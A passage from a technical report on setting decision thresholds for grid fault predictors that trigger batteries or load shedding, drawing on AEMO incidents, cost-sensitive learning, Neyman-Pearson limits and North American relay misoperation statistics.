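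The Czech incident of 4 July 2025 shows how little time there can be to stop a fault from spreading. A transmission line tripped at 11:51:08 after an automatic attempt to put one of its phases back into service failed (*Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025*, 2025). The surrounding area was still connected to the rest of the grid at three points. Within five seconds, several power plants had detected a frequency deviation and switched to a control mode in which each adjusts its output to the frequency it measures. The grid then lost generation as well as the line.

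The value of lost load does not include damage to equipment, so a designer has to add the cost of any damage that the battery's response could have prevented. For example, a battery may keep a line from overheating, but it can't undo a short circuit inside a transformer.

A miss also matters less when the battery is slow, because the response would have achieved less. AEMO has found that a significant proportion of Australia's large batteries respond 500 milliseconds to a second late when a fault also lowers the voltage where they connect. Their controls can hold the output at its pre-fault level even though the frequency is changing. AEMO typically sees this in grid-following batteries, whose inverters synchronise to the voltage already on the grid. Grid-forming batteries, whose inverters set a voltage of their own, have generally delivered the expected response. The standard test doesn't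 reveal the delay because it changes the frequency without lowering the voltage. If generators can fall out of step in about a second, a battery that starts a second late may prevent almost nothing, which would put e close to zero.

### How the grid's state changes the cost

The flow on the link between South Australia and Victoria can reverse the ranking of the two errors. Consider a 100 MW battery in South Australia and a classifier that should trigger it when the state loses generation:

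| Flow on the link | False discharge of 100 MW | Missed loss of generation |
|---|---|---|
| High import into the state | Reduces the import and relieves the link | Raises the import, and the link may open |
| Near zero | Sends a small surplus to Victoria | The link has room to supply the shortfall |
| Export close to the limit | Raises the export, possibly above the limit | Reduces the export and relieves the link |

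When the state is importing a lot of power, a false alarm costs a few thousand dollars and a miss may black out the state. When it is exporting a lot, the false alarm is the dangerous error, and a miss may cause no loss beyond the failed generator's output. Assigning one fixed cost to each error averages over these cases and gives the wrong cost in both.

Spare capacity has a similar effect. If a missed fault takes out a unit, other generators with plenty of room to increase their output can replace it before anyone needs to shed load. On a hot evening with every unit running, the same miss leads to load shedding. A false discharge also does more harm that evening, because the battery's remaining energy is most valuable when the grid is short of power.

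The effect of a battery's response also depends on the condition of individual lines. Heat reduced the capacity of one Victorian line from 500 to 70 MVA in January 2026, according to AEMO. A 100 MW discharge that had to leave through such a line would be harmless on a mild day but would overload the line in that heat. AEMO also warns about batteries whose output operators have limited because a line is out of service. Such a battery may still be obliged to respond to frequency changes, and doing so could push the remaining lines past their limits. AEMO does not yet know how a battery would behave in some of these cases.

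Even a correct warning can trigger the wrong response. Data centres may switch to their own backup power when an ordinary fault disturbs the voltage, and AEMO expects their number to grow quickly. A fault near several of them could cut demand and leave the grid with surplus power. If the scheme treats every fault as a loss of generation and discharges a battery, it adds to the surplus.

### The wrong forecasts of 19 August 2025

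The best-documented case of software acting automatically on a wrong prediction comes from forecast-driven dispatch. Software received a wrong forecast of how much power wind and solar farms could generate and acted on it, changing the grid's physical state. The forecast did not concern faults, but a fault predictor with direct control would follow the same sequence.

AEMO's dispatch software sets targets for large generators every five minutes so that supply matches demand. For wind and solar farms, it uses forecasts of available output. AEMO makes its own forecasts, but owners can submit forecasts from an outside provider instead. *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces AEMO's declaration that on 19 August 2025 one provider's software update set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero from 11:45 to 12:15.

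The dispatch software gave these plants targets of 0 MW and scheduled other generators to meet the demand, but many of the plants kept generating almost as much as before. McArdle explains that the software had not applied the cap that requires a wind or solar farm to stay at its target. The grid therefore received both the plants' power and the power meant to replace it, a surplus of about 1,550 MW. AEMO's quarterly frequency report, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), gives about 1,700 MW at one point.

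The frequency was 50.027 Hz at 11:44. It passed 50.15 Hz, the upper limit of the normal band, at 11:52:44, according to WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike* (2025). It peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06 and took 1,139 seconds (19 minutes) to return to the normal band. The deviation was small compared with those in a blackout, but it was the only one on the mainland that quarter to last more than five minutes without an identified contingency.

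High frequency doesn't trigger load shedding, and the costs that McArdle and AEMO describe fell on generators and the reserve market. Some plants' automatic controls reduced output as the frequency rose, so the plants lost sales at what McArdle calls quite attractive prices, and their owners may be able to claim compensation. AEMO also required more reserve for lowering the frequency. *Mainland Frequency Spikes to 50.2 on Tue 19th August 2025* (Corbet, 2025) reproduces the notice cancelling that increase at 12:45, about half an hour after the frequency had recovered.

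If every plant had followed its target, the wrong forecasts would mostly have wasted cheap wind and solar power, because other generators would have replaced it. The surplus arose because the dispatch software acted on the forecasts but the plants did not. Two automatic systems that respond differently to the same false alarm can do more harm than either would alone.

The consequences also depended on the time of day, because at midnight a forecast of zero output would have been correct for every solar farm. If a large generator had tripped during the 19 minutes, the surplus would have covered part of the loss. If a large consumer had disconnected instead, the frequency would have risen further, and some of the grid's ability to lower it was already in use.

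The provider ended the error by withdrawing all its forecasts, and AEMO's system automatically switched to AEMO's own. AEMO then moved the affected plants to its internal forecasts and kept the provider's out of dispatch until it was satisfied that the added risk had passed. The provider changed how it releases software and planned further improvements. AEMO also declared a scheduling error. Australia had no explicit frequency standard for this type of event, and AEMO proposed that the Reliability Panel, which sets such standards, consider creating one.

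### When a false alarm costs more than a miss

In a simulation, either a false alarm or a miss can do more harm with the same detector, depending on how accurate the response is. *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (Lakshminarayana, Yau and Teo, 2017) studies a controller that regulates voltage using sensor readings. An attacker changes some readings, and a detector triggers an automatic correction when a reading looks wrong. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues, 2019) extends the work with formulas for the harm each error causes. The detector uses a statistical test, not a learned classifier, to look for false data, but the trade-off is similar to that of a fault predictor.

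The controller predicts the next reading. The detector squares the difference between the actual reading and the prediction, then divides the square by the variance that ordinary noise would produce. It raises an alarm if the result, g, is greater than a threshold, η. With no attack and no earlier false alarm, noise alone would push g above a threshold of 5 in about 2.5% of readings. At a threshold of 0, every reading raises an alarm.

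After an alarm, the controller subtracts its estimate of the attacker's change from the reading. In the simulation, this estimate equals the true change plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If there is no attack, the true change is zero, so the correction only adds the random error to a good reading. A false alarm therefore does no harm if σ is zero, and does more harm as σ rises.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues measured cost as the squared error in the controller's estimate of the voltage or other quantity, added up over time. For false alarms, they simulated the system without attacks and compared it with one whose detector never makes a mistake. For misses, they made the same comparison under the most harmful attack. They tested σ at 0, 5, 10 and 15. Raising the threshold reduced the cost of false alarms and increased the cost of misses. With σ at 0 or 5, false alarms cost very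 little even at a low threshold, so an operator could make the detector sensitive. With σ at 15, false alarms at a threshold of 0 cost more than misses at a threshold of 5.

The difference comes from the size of a false correction relative to the estimate's usual error. In normal operation, the model's estimate is off by about 1.6 units, and the controller moves it by about 27% of any unexpected change in a reading. A false correction with σ at 5 typically shifts the estimate by about 1.4 units, less than its usual error. With σ at 15, the shift is about 4 units, more than twice the usual error, and part of it carries over into later steps.

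These costs come from a generic model with one variable. In a separate simulation of a 9-bus grid, Lakshminarayana and colleagues found that the worst undetected attack pulled one voltage down to 0.65 of its nominal value, against a target of 0.835. The cost comparison also leaves out how often attacks happen, since it measures false alarms with no attacks and misses with an attack under way. If attacks are rare, false alarms would make up a larger share of the total cost. The study also uses worst-case attacks, which tend to exaggerate the cost of misses compared with ordinary faults, because faults aren't designed to do the most harm. Even so, false alarms cost more than misses in some settings.

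For a battery, an accurate correction means responding with the right amount of power. If nothing has failed, the shortfall that South Australia's newest scheme calculates should be close to zero, so a response of that size would do little harm. The original scheme shed a single block of load, so a false alarm disconnected as much load as a correct response to a large event.

False alarms and misses can also be compared by how much supply time each loses. *Online Disturbance Prediction for Enhanced Availability in Smart Grids* (Kaitovic, 2017) does this for voltage sags, brief drops in voltage that can stop sensitive equipment. It calculates availability, the share of time for which a system delivers proper service, using a Markov model. Such a model represents a system as a set of states, such as working or failed, and assigns a rate to each move between them. Kaitovic uses it to compare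 waiting for a failure with using a prediction either to prevent the failure or to prepare for a quicker recovery.

Real data on sags were scarce, so Kaitovic simulated a 14-bus distribution network, inserted faults and trained machine-learning classifiers on the results. The case study varies the number of sags a year and the delay of the tap changer, a device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. Kaitovic concludes that acting on predictions could cut the time without proper service to as little as about a tenth, an improvement similar to that from installing expensive high-reliability components. Kaitovic also designed a measure for tuning a predictor to maximise availability, because tuning it for a general accuracy score may not give the least downtime.

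A simplified calculation shows why the precision of the warnings matters so much. Suppose a network has 100 sags a year and each stops equipment for ten seconds, a total of 1,000 seconds. A predictor catches 90 of them in time to prevent the stoppage, leaving 100 seconds of stoppage from the ten it misses. Suppose also that each false alarm interrupts the equipment for one second. At 90% precision, the predictor gives ten false alarms, and the total falls to 110 seconds. At 10% precision, it gives 810 false alarms, and the total is 910 seconds, hardly better than with no predictor. The false alarms then cause about eight times as much lost time as the misses, although a single miss stops the equipment for ten times as long as a single false alarm.

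## Calculating the decision threshold from the costs

The more a response costs, the more probable a fault should be before the response starts. The decision threshold, p*, can be calculated from the cost of acting (a), the loss from an unmitigated fault (L) and the fraction of that loss that the response prevents (e). Researchers have tested cost-based thresholds on learned classifiers, mostly with simulated grid data, but none of these tests included a battery.

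### Deriving the rule

Each of the four outcomes has a cost, measured from the case in which no fault occurs and the system does nothing:

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | a + (1 − e)L | a |
| **System stays still** | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a fault. Acting costs a for certain and the remaining loss, (1 − e)L, with probability p, so its expected cost is a + p(1 − e)L. The expected cost of staying still is pL. Acting is cheaper when

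a + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides gives

p·e·L > a

The left side is the loss that the response prevents on average. The system should act when this is greater than the cost of acting, so the threshold is

p* = a / (eL)

This is a special case of a formula that the computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived for any choice between two options:

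p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with not acting, which is a. C_FN is the extra cost of a miss compared with acting, which is eL − a. They add up to eL, so the two formulas give the same threshold. If eL is less than a, the response costs more than the loss it can prevent, even when a fault is certain, so the system should never use it.

Elkan warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. His example is a published dataset on German bank loans, whose cost table assigns 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. The two costs should be equal, because the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. A grid engineer would make the same mistake by entering a cost of a for a false alarm, L for a miss and zero for both correct decisions. The threshold would then be a / (a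 + L), which leaves out the cost of a correct response and the damage it can't prevent. With a at $1 million, L at $2 million and e at 0.9, that gives 33% instead of the correct 56%.

The rule also assumes that a response costs the same whether or not a fault follows, but a false discharge can do extra harm by creating a power surplus. If that harm averages h, then C_FP is a + h and the threshold becomes (a + h) / (eL + h). For a battery where a is $10,000 and eL is $1.2 million, an h of $50,000 raises the threshold from 0.8% to 4.8%.

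### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes a decision every quarter of an hour, or 35,040 times a year, for a part of the grid that has ten faults a year. It catches 90% of the faults and gives a false warning in 0.1% of the other quarter-hours. That makes nine correct warnings and about 35 false ones a year, so its precision is 9 out of 44, or about 20%. An unmitigated fault costs $2 million. Discharging a battery costs $10,000 and prevents 60% of the loss. Shedding load costs $1 million, roughly the value of 200 MW for ten minutes at $30,000 per MWh, and prevents 90% of the loss. All these numbers are illustrative.

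| | Battery | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per fault caught (eL) | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Threshold (p*) | 0.83% | 56% |
| Cost of 44 responses | $0.44 million | $44 million |
| Loss prevented in nine faults | $10.8 million | $16.2 million |
| Net result for the year | Gain of $10.4 million | Loss of $27.8 million |

With no response, the ten faults would cost $20 million a year. The battery reduces this to about $9.6 million. Load shedding prevents more of the loss from each fault, but it raises the total to almost $48 million because the 35 false alarms alone cost $35 million.

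Comparing the precision with the threshold gives the same answer. A group of warnings is worth acting on if its precision is above a / (eL). A precision of 20% is far above the 0.83% threshold but well below the 56% threshold.

But precision is an average over all the warnings, and some are more likely to be right than others. Suppose the classifier gives eight of the 44 warnings a high probability, and faults follow six of those eight. Shedding load on only these eight warnings costs $8 million and prevents $10.8 million of losses, a net gain of $2.8 million.

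This gain disappears if the battery has already responded. Suppose the battery alone prevents 60% of the loss, and the battery and load shedding together prevent 90%. Load shedding then prevents only another 30%, or $600,000, and costs $1 million, so it would lose money even if the fault were certain.

For the battery, the classifier in this example is too cautious about predicting faults. Preventing one fault avoids $1.2 million of damage, enough to pay for 120 responses. The operator should therefore lower the threshold if that would catch the tenth fault with 100 more false alarms, but not if it would add 130. This calculation treats a as constant, although a battery that discharges more often is more likely to be empty when a real fault occurs.

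### Errors in the inputs

L and e affect the threshold only through their product, so halving either one doubles the threshold. If the designer assumes that L is $2 million when it is really $1 million, the battery acts at fault probabilities above 0.83% instead of 1.67%. The error changes only the decisions between those two probabilities, and each wrong decision costs little. At a probability of 1%, for example, acting costs $10,000 and prevents an expected loss of $6,000.

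The battery in the worked example would still save money with much larger errors in L or e. Its 44 responses pay for themselves if L is above about $81,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of the estimate. If L is correct, they pay for themselves if e is above about 0.024. A battery that responds a second late, as some Australian batteries do during faults, could have an e below that. Load shedding on all 44 warnings would lose money even if it prevented the entire loss each time. It would break even only if L were about $5.4 million.

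Poor calibration can cost more because it can affect many decisions in the same way. Suppose the classifier gives a 5% probability of a fault in each of 1,000 quarter-hours, but faults follow in only five of them (0.5%). The battery discharges 1,000 times at a total cost of $10 million and prevents $6 million of losses. With accurate probabilities, it would not have discharged, avoiding a net loss of $4 million.

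Training data with too many faults have a similar effect. If faults occur in only one of every 3,504 quarter-hours but make up half the training data, the classifier's uncorrected fault probability would have to reach 96.7% before the battery should act, and 99.98% before the system should shed load. Elkan proves the general formula for the correction.

Developers sometimes change the mix of training examples so that the classifier's usual 50% threshold has the same effect as the threshold they want. For the battery, they would keep only one in 119 of the examples without a fault. Elkan argues against this, finding that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities.

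Keeping the threshold separate also lets an operator change it without retraining the model. In Elkan's example, a credit card company loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, so it should refuse a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. On the grid, L might be $20 million when a link is close to its import limit and $100,000 when it is far below it. The battery's threshold would be 0.08% in the first case and 17% in the second.

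### Moving the threshold with the risk

Cremer and Strbac apply an adjustable threshold to survival prediction. They train a separate classifier for each contingency with AdaBoost, which builds 100 very small decision trees in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. Each classifier's score is the weighted share of its trees that vote "secure", from 0 to 1.

Platt calibration converts the score into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve to 875 examples. On a simulated 6-bus grid, this reduced the average squared gap between prediction and observed frequency from 0.077 to 0.003. Cremer and Strbac found that applying cost-based thresholds to the uncalibrated scores led to high risk, especially where a miss cost far more than a false alarm.

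Their threshold depends on how likely the contingency is. Let q be the probability that the grid would not survive the contingency, and c the probability that the contingency happens. The classifier labels the grid insecure when

q × c × (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (1 − c) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm and c is 0.02%, the classifier should label the grid insecure when q is above 33%. If a storm raises c to 0.2%, the threshold falls to about 5%. To update the threshold, the operator only has to enter the new value of c.

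The formula leaves out the cost of a precaution taken when the grid was insecure but the line stayed in service, because it counts that precaution as correct. An operator who pays for every precaution should use p* = a / (eL), which raises the threshold in this example from 33% to 50%. The difference matters for a battery, since each discharge costs money.

Cremer and Strbac also use these costs to rank cases for simulation. The risk of each case is the expected cost of relying on the prediction, multiplied by the probability of its operating condition. Predictions close to the threshold tend to rank near the top because the two possible errors have similar expected costs there.

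They tested this on data from the French grid, which has 1,886 buses and 1,955 lines. They combined 1,500 operating conditions with 11 contingencies, and the classifiers alone were wrong in 1,093 of the 16,500 resulting cases, about 7%. Simulating the 2,215 riskiest cases found half of these errors. About one simulation in four found an error, compared with one in 15 for cases picked at random. The remaining risk halved after 1,167 simulations. A full simulation of the French grid takes about 57 seconds on a computing cluster, so an operator would have to run many at once, because running 1,167 one after another would take more than 18 hours.

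The paper's most prominent result, up to 95% fewer simulations, comes from the 6-bus grid, where 104 simulations out of 3,000 found every error. On the French grid, half the errors remained after 13% of the cases were simulated. Cremer and Strbac judged security by a static measure of line overloads instead of the full dynamics, and drew the costs and contingency probabilities at random from short lists. The results therefore show how well the method orders the checks, but not how much money it would save.

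### Comparing classifiers with cost curves

A classifier that is best at one ratio of costs may not be best at another. Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, use cost curves to compare classifiers over a range of costs and base rates. The horizontal axis is a single number, x, which is the share of the total possible cost of errors that comes from misses. If b is the base rate,

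x = b·C_FN / [b·C_FN + (1 − b)·C_FP]

Each threshold setting of a classifier is a straight line on the graph:

cost = (miss rate) × x + (false alarm rate) × (1 − x)

A cost of 1 means that every decision is wrong. Each possible threshold gives a line, and the classifier's cost curve consists of the lowest point on any of these lines at each x.

In the worked example, x is 3.3% for the battery. The classifier's cost is 0.43%, compared with 3.3% for never acting. For load shedding, x is only 0.02%, and the classifier's cost of 0.10% is more than four times that of never acting. The two cost lines cross at x = 0.11%, so at its present setting the classifier is worth using for any response with x above 0.11%.

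Bugaje and colleagues trained decision trees using 264,000 simulations of 22 line faults on a 68-bus grid. When they ignored costs, misses made up a growing share of the errors as insecure cases became rarer in the data. When they shifted the threshold to treat a miss as twice as costly as a false alarm, that share fell considerably, but misses still increased as insecure cases became rarer. They explain that the trees had fewer insecure examples to learn from.

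They also compared a smaller tree with a larger one when the estimated cost ratio was wrong by 20%. In the less favourable direction, the error raised the smaller tree's cost by 13% and the larger tree's by 18%. They prefer the smaller tree because it is less sensitive to the error and easier for an engineer to read. But the larger tree had the lower cost in every case, including this one (0.033 against 0.035). The paper reports a 5% reduction in operating cost, but that figure is the difference between the 18% and 13% increases, not a saving that an operator would see.

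These figures cover values of x from 0.8 to 1, where misses account for most of the possible cost. For a fault predictor in service, x may be close to 0, as in the worked example, because faults are so rare that false alarms account for most of the possible cost. Bugaje and colleagues used their French grid data only to measure computing times.

### Putting error costs into dispatch

A threshold suits a yes-or-no response, but dispatch software has to choose an output for every generator. Researchers have tried including the cost of prediction errors in that choice. This is related to decision-focused learning, in which developers train a model to reduce the cost of the decisions based on its predictions rather than to reduce its prediction errors.

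*Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (Sohag, Dina and Wollega, 2026) applies the idea to a classifier that detects cyberattacks, not faults. The method assigns a penalty to each false alarm and miss and adds up the penalties for each generator. It converts the totals into shares, multiplies them by a scaling factor and adds the results to the generators' operating costs. The dispatch software then finds the cheapest way to meet demand, which tends to move output away from generators where the classifier makes many errors.

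The software repeats this for 100 rounds, each time multiplying the input data by the classifier's latest coefficients, retraining the classifier and recalculating the dispatch. At the end, it keeps the round with the lowest cost. The best improvement was about 0.2% on one dataset and about 0.07% on the other.

These gains are small, and they are not direct evidence of savings. Sohag and colleagues chose the penalties by trying many values and keeping those that gave the lowest dispatch cost, which includes the penalties. They did not estimate what a miss or a false alarm would cost an operator. The dispatch cost determines which round the software keeps, but doesn't affect how the classifier learns within a round. An operator can calculate the penalties only afterwards, once it is clear which predictions were wrong.

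### Are the inputs too uncertain to use?

Engineers rarely know L or the probability of a contingency precisely, but any threshold they choose implies assumptions about both. A designer who sets the battery's threshold at 50% without considering costs is treating the preventable loss from a fault as $20,000, only twice the cost of a discharge. Writing down a rough estimate lets others challenge it.

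A rough estimate of the loss L is often enough to decide whether to act on a warning. Suppose L is between $0.5 million and $8 million, and the battery would prevent between 30% and 80% of it. The threshold is then between 0.16% and 6.7%, so a warning with a 20% chance of being right is worth acting on throughout that range. For load shedding that prevents between 80% and 100% of the loss, the threshold could be as low as 12.5%, or load shedding might not be worthwhile even if a fault were certain. Whether to act on the same warning then depends on L, and a better estimate of L would be worth paying for.

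Cremer and Strbac tested the effect of wrong inputs on the French grid. When the cost or probability of one contingency was wrong by a factor of 100, the risk fell only slightly more slowly as they checked more cases. The risk rose significantly when the costs or the probabilities of all 11 contingencies were ten times too high, and drastically when both were. Two tenfold errors multiply into a hundredfold error, which would lower the threshold from 67% to about 2% if a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and the contingency probability was 0.05%. An error that affects every estimate in the same direction therefore deserves more attention than a large error in one of them. The method still did better than a standard classifier in all these tests.

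Very low probabilities are also hard to check. If a classifier's 0.83% predictions are accurate, a designer would expect ten faults in 1,200 quarter-hours with that prediction, give or take about three by chance. That is barely enough to tell 0.83% from half that figure, and a single line could take years to produce 1,200 quarter-hours at that level. Combining the records of similar lines would help. If the designer can't estimate L even roughly, perhaps because it depends on the chance of a blackout, they can set the threshold from a limit on false operations instead.

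### Why operators seldom use probabilities in real time

The N-1 criterion doesn't require probabilities, because all the contingencies on an operator's list count equally. The EU-funded research project GARPUR surveyed grid operators and the research literature. Its *State of the art on reliability assessment in power systems* reports that operators use probabilistic methods to some extent in long-term planning, but that these methods are "almost absent" from short-term operation.

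According to CORDIS's *New reliability criteria for power system management*, a summary on the EU's research website, the project's trials included one in which the French operator found that the new approach would give similar reliability to N-1 at lower cost, and another in which Iceland's operator displayed risk in real time in its control room. GARPUR's *Transition roadmap*, however, lists technical and regulatory obstacles to wider use. Cremer and Strbac attribute the slow adoption mainly to a conservative operating tradition. Operators see probabilistic criteria as complex and are satisfied with the results of their current rules.

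European law now requires transmission operators to develop a common method for probabilistic risk assessment by the end of 2027, which they intend to use alongside N-1. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) describes N-1 as easy to understand and "thus easier to trust", and lists the cost of new systems and the quality of data among the operators' concerns. Of the 21 operators that answered its survey, 38% calculated the energy customers would lose as part of their security assessments, and about 43% recorded the weather at the time of a contingency. Operators also reported that too many faults had unknown causes.

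ENTSO-E planned to start with a method from Norway's grid operator, Statnett, for calculating the hourly probability that an overhead line fails. The method takes the average failure rate for all lines at a given voltage and adjusts it using each line's own failure record. It then uses past weather at each tower to estimate how the chance of failure rises as the weather gets more severe, and applies the result to the forecast. It doesn't account for wind direction or cover cables and transformers. Its output could serve as the contingency probability c in Cremer and Strbac's formula.

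Methods for estimating L are less developed. ENTSO-E proposed to simulate each contingency and estimate the cost of the lost supply, but to assign a "very high" or infinite cost if the simulation showed a cascade. If L is infinite, p* is zero, and any chance of a cascade would justify any response. A threshold based on costs therefore needs a finite cost for the worst outcomes.

The work was still at an early stage in 2025. ENTSO-E's *85th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2025) records that in April the team was developing a proof of concept to test whether the theory applied to real grids, and needed network models and people to run them. In December, ENTSO-E (2025) reported progress in collecting data and testing the probability calculations.

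Researchers are building tools that could run in control rooms. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard that estimates how likely a random line fault is to overload other lines, and demonstrates it on the Israeli grid. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) also proposes calculating probabilities, but not displaying them directly, because operators are used to severity scores, counts of violated limits and ranked lists. The tool would instead use the probabilities to choose which contingencies to simulate in detail.

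An automatic scheme avoids part of this problem because nobody has to interpret a probability in the seconds before it acts. But the engineers who approve it still have to trust the predicted probabilities, and they can't check whether these are well calibrated without reliable fault records.

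## Setting the threshold with a limit on false operations

Engineers who can't agree on the cost of a blackout may still agree on how many false operations a year they will accept. They can then choose the threshold that misses the fewest faults within that limit. Evidence on how often protection operates falsely comes mostly from rule-based relays in North America. The one study here that tested learned detectors under such a limit used simulated faults, and neither kind of evidence covers batteries.

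### Fewest misses within the limit

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out this method in 1933. The designer sets a limit, α, on the false-trip rate, which is the share of no-fault decisions that result in a trip. Among the thresholds that meet this limit, the designer picks the one with the lowest missed-trip rate, which is the share of decisions during a fault that do not result in a trip.

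For example, a developer might test a forecaster on 10,000 quiet hours and 100 hours with faults, with these results:

| Threshold | False warnings | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 12 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 2 | 35 |

A limit of 0.1% allows ten false warnings, so the developer chooses the 30% threshold, which misses 20 faults. The 40% threshold also meets the limit but misses 15 more.

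Neyman and Pearson proved that the best possible rule divides the likelihood of the measurements during a fault by their likelihood without one, and acts when the ratio is high enough. A classifier therefore only has to rank cases in the right order. Unlike the cost-based threshold p*, this method doesn't require calibrated probabilities or a known base rate.

A limit on false operations still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the limit leads to a threshold of 30% and the probabilities are accurate, the design treats a miss as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (70 divided by 30). An engineer who finds that ratio absurd has a reason to change the limit.

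The main drawback is that a fixed limit does not account for how likely a fault is at the moment. If a storm makes faults ten times as common, a cost-based rule acts on evidence about a tenth as strong, while a fixed limit requires the same evidence as on a calm day. The limit also does not cap misses, so a poor detector can meet it by hardly ever tripping.

### How engineers set ordinary relays

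Relay engineers normally set a limit on a measured quantity, with a margin on each side, rather than starting from an error rate. For example, if a line carries at most 800 A in normal use and the weakest fault its relay must clear draws 2,400 A, a setting of 1,200 A leaves room for an unusually heavy load and for a fault weaker than expected.

Other relays divide voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is. The estimate can be off by several per cent, so engineers commonly set such a relay to trip immediately only for faults on the nearest 80% or so of its line. For faults on the rest of the line and part of the next one, it waits a few tenths of a second so the next line's relay can act first.

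The fault currents come from a computer model of the grid, so errors in the model cause errors in the settings. The *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, recommends written standards for checking the model and choosing which contingencies to consider. It also recommends standard templates for settings and, for critical lines, tests of real relays against a simulated grid.

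If a relay operates wrongly anyway, its owner has to find out why. NERC's mandatory standard *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* gives owners 120 days after a breaker operates to identify whether their equipment misoperated. Once they find a cause, they have 60 days to write a plan to correct it or explain why they won't. The standard sets no maximum rate of false operations.

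A learned detector combines hundreds of inputs, so its designer can't set the threshold by leaving a margin on a single current. The designer has to measure how often the detector is wrong, which makes an explicit limit on false operations more useful than it is for an ordinary relay.

### What the misoperation records show

A misoperation is any failure of an element's protection to work as intended, including tripping when no trip was needed, failing to trip and tripping too slowly. *Misoperation Review 2024 Q2* (2024), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, counts a slow trip only if the delay made the protection of at least one other element operate.

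North American protection systems operated 19,370 times in 2024 and had 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). On the western grid it was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years. It was 4.3% there in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

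These totals don't separate false operations from failures to operate. WECC gives the split for three groups of causes, which together account for 150 of the 214 western misoperations in 2024:

| Cause | Trip with no fault | Unnecessary trip during a fault | Failure to trip | Slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings, logic or design | 25 | 70 | 4 | 5 |
| Relay failure | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
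| Communication failure | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 79 | 4 | 5 |

Unnecessary trips make up 94% of the total. Most happened during a real fault, when the protection disconnected more than it needed to, such as a healthy line next to the faulted one. The pattern is stable, with unnecessary trips making up 93% of misoperations from wrong settings, logic or design from 2020 to 2024. *NERC MISOPS*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category across North America.

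WECC attributes the imbalance to a general practice of favouring dependability over scheme security. That makes sense for a line relay, because an uncleared fault keeps heating expensive equipment until more distant relays disconnect a larger area, whereas a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can usually run without one healthy line. That doesn't mean a scheme that sheds load should also favour dependability.

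NERC has tried to score how much each misoperation matters. The kind of error makes up 40% of the score, and the rest depends on voltage, equipment and cause. In WECC's *Misoperation Severity Index* (2024), a failure to trip or a slow trip during a fault gets 1 point for the kind of error. An unnecessary trip gets 0.667 during a fault and 0.333 without one. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports one of the highest scores, 0.94 out of 1, for a failure to disconnect a generator during a fault on a 345 kV connection, caused by an error staff left behind after working on the equipment. The points are expert judgements, not estimates of cost, so a designer can't expect a sensible threshold from using them in the formula for p*.

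The misoperation rate is easy to misread because it divides misoperations by the total number of operations. It resembles the share of warnings that are wrong, and is a poor guide to how often a relay errs in quiet conditions. If faults become rarer and false trips stay the same, the rate rises. ReliabilityFirst, which covers the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region, sees higher rates in winter and autumn quarters because there is less lightning and vegetation to cause real faults. NERC partly attributes the northeastern rate of 12.3% in 2024 to a drop in the number of operations.

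A rate per piece of equipment is more useful for comparison with a learned detector. WECC counts about 8,000 lines, transformers and converters in its region. With 214 misoperations in 2024, the rate was roughly one per piece of equipment every 37 years.

Misoperations occur in a large share of serious disturbances, including 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024. NERC's statistics would not include a false battery discharge, however, because the misoperation standard excludes remedial action schemes, the kind of scheme that would trigger the battery.

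The causes of misoperations also affect how well a threshold can limit false operations. Wrong settings caused 41% of the western misoperations in 2024, and mistakes made during work on equipment, mostly wiring errors, caused others. A learned detector connected to a reversed current sensor would receive data unlike anything in its tests, so its measured false-trip rate would no longer apply.

### Learned detectors under a 0.1% limit

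Oelhaf and colleagues applied the Neyman–Pearson rule to their fault detectors, with a limit on false trips of 0.1% of the overlapping 20-millisecond windows. Their dataset, PROTECT-90, has 9,022 simulated faults. Each one-second episode contains a fault, with some normal operation before it and after it clears.

The study compared three learned detectors with a simple reference rule. The detectors were gradient-boosted trees, a convolutional neural network that works directly on the waveforms, and logistic regression, a linear model. The rule trips when the currents in the three phases are unequal enough, so it can hardly detect a fault that affects all three equally.

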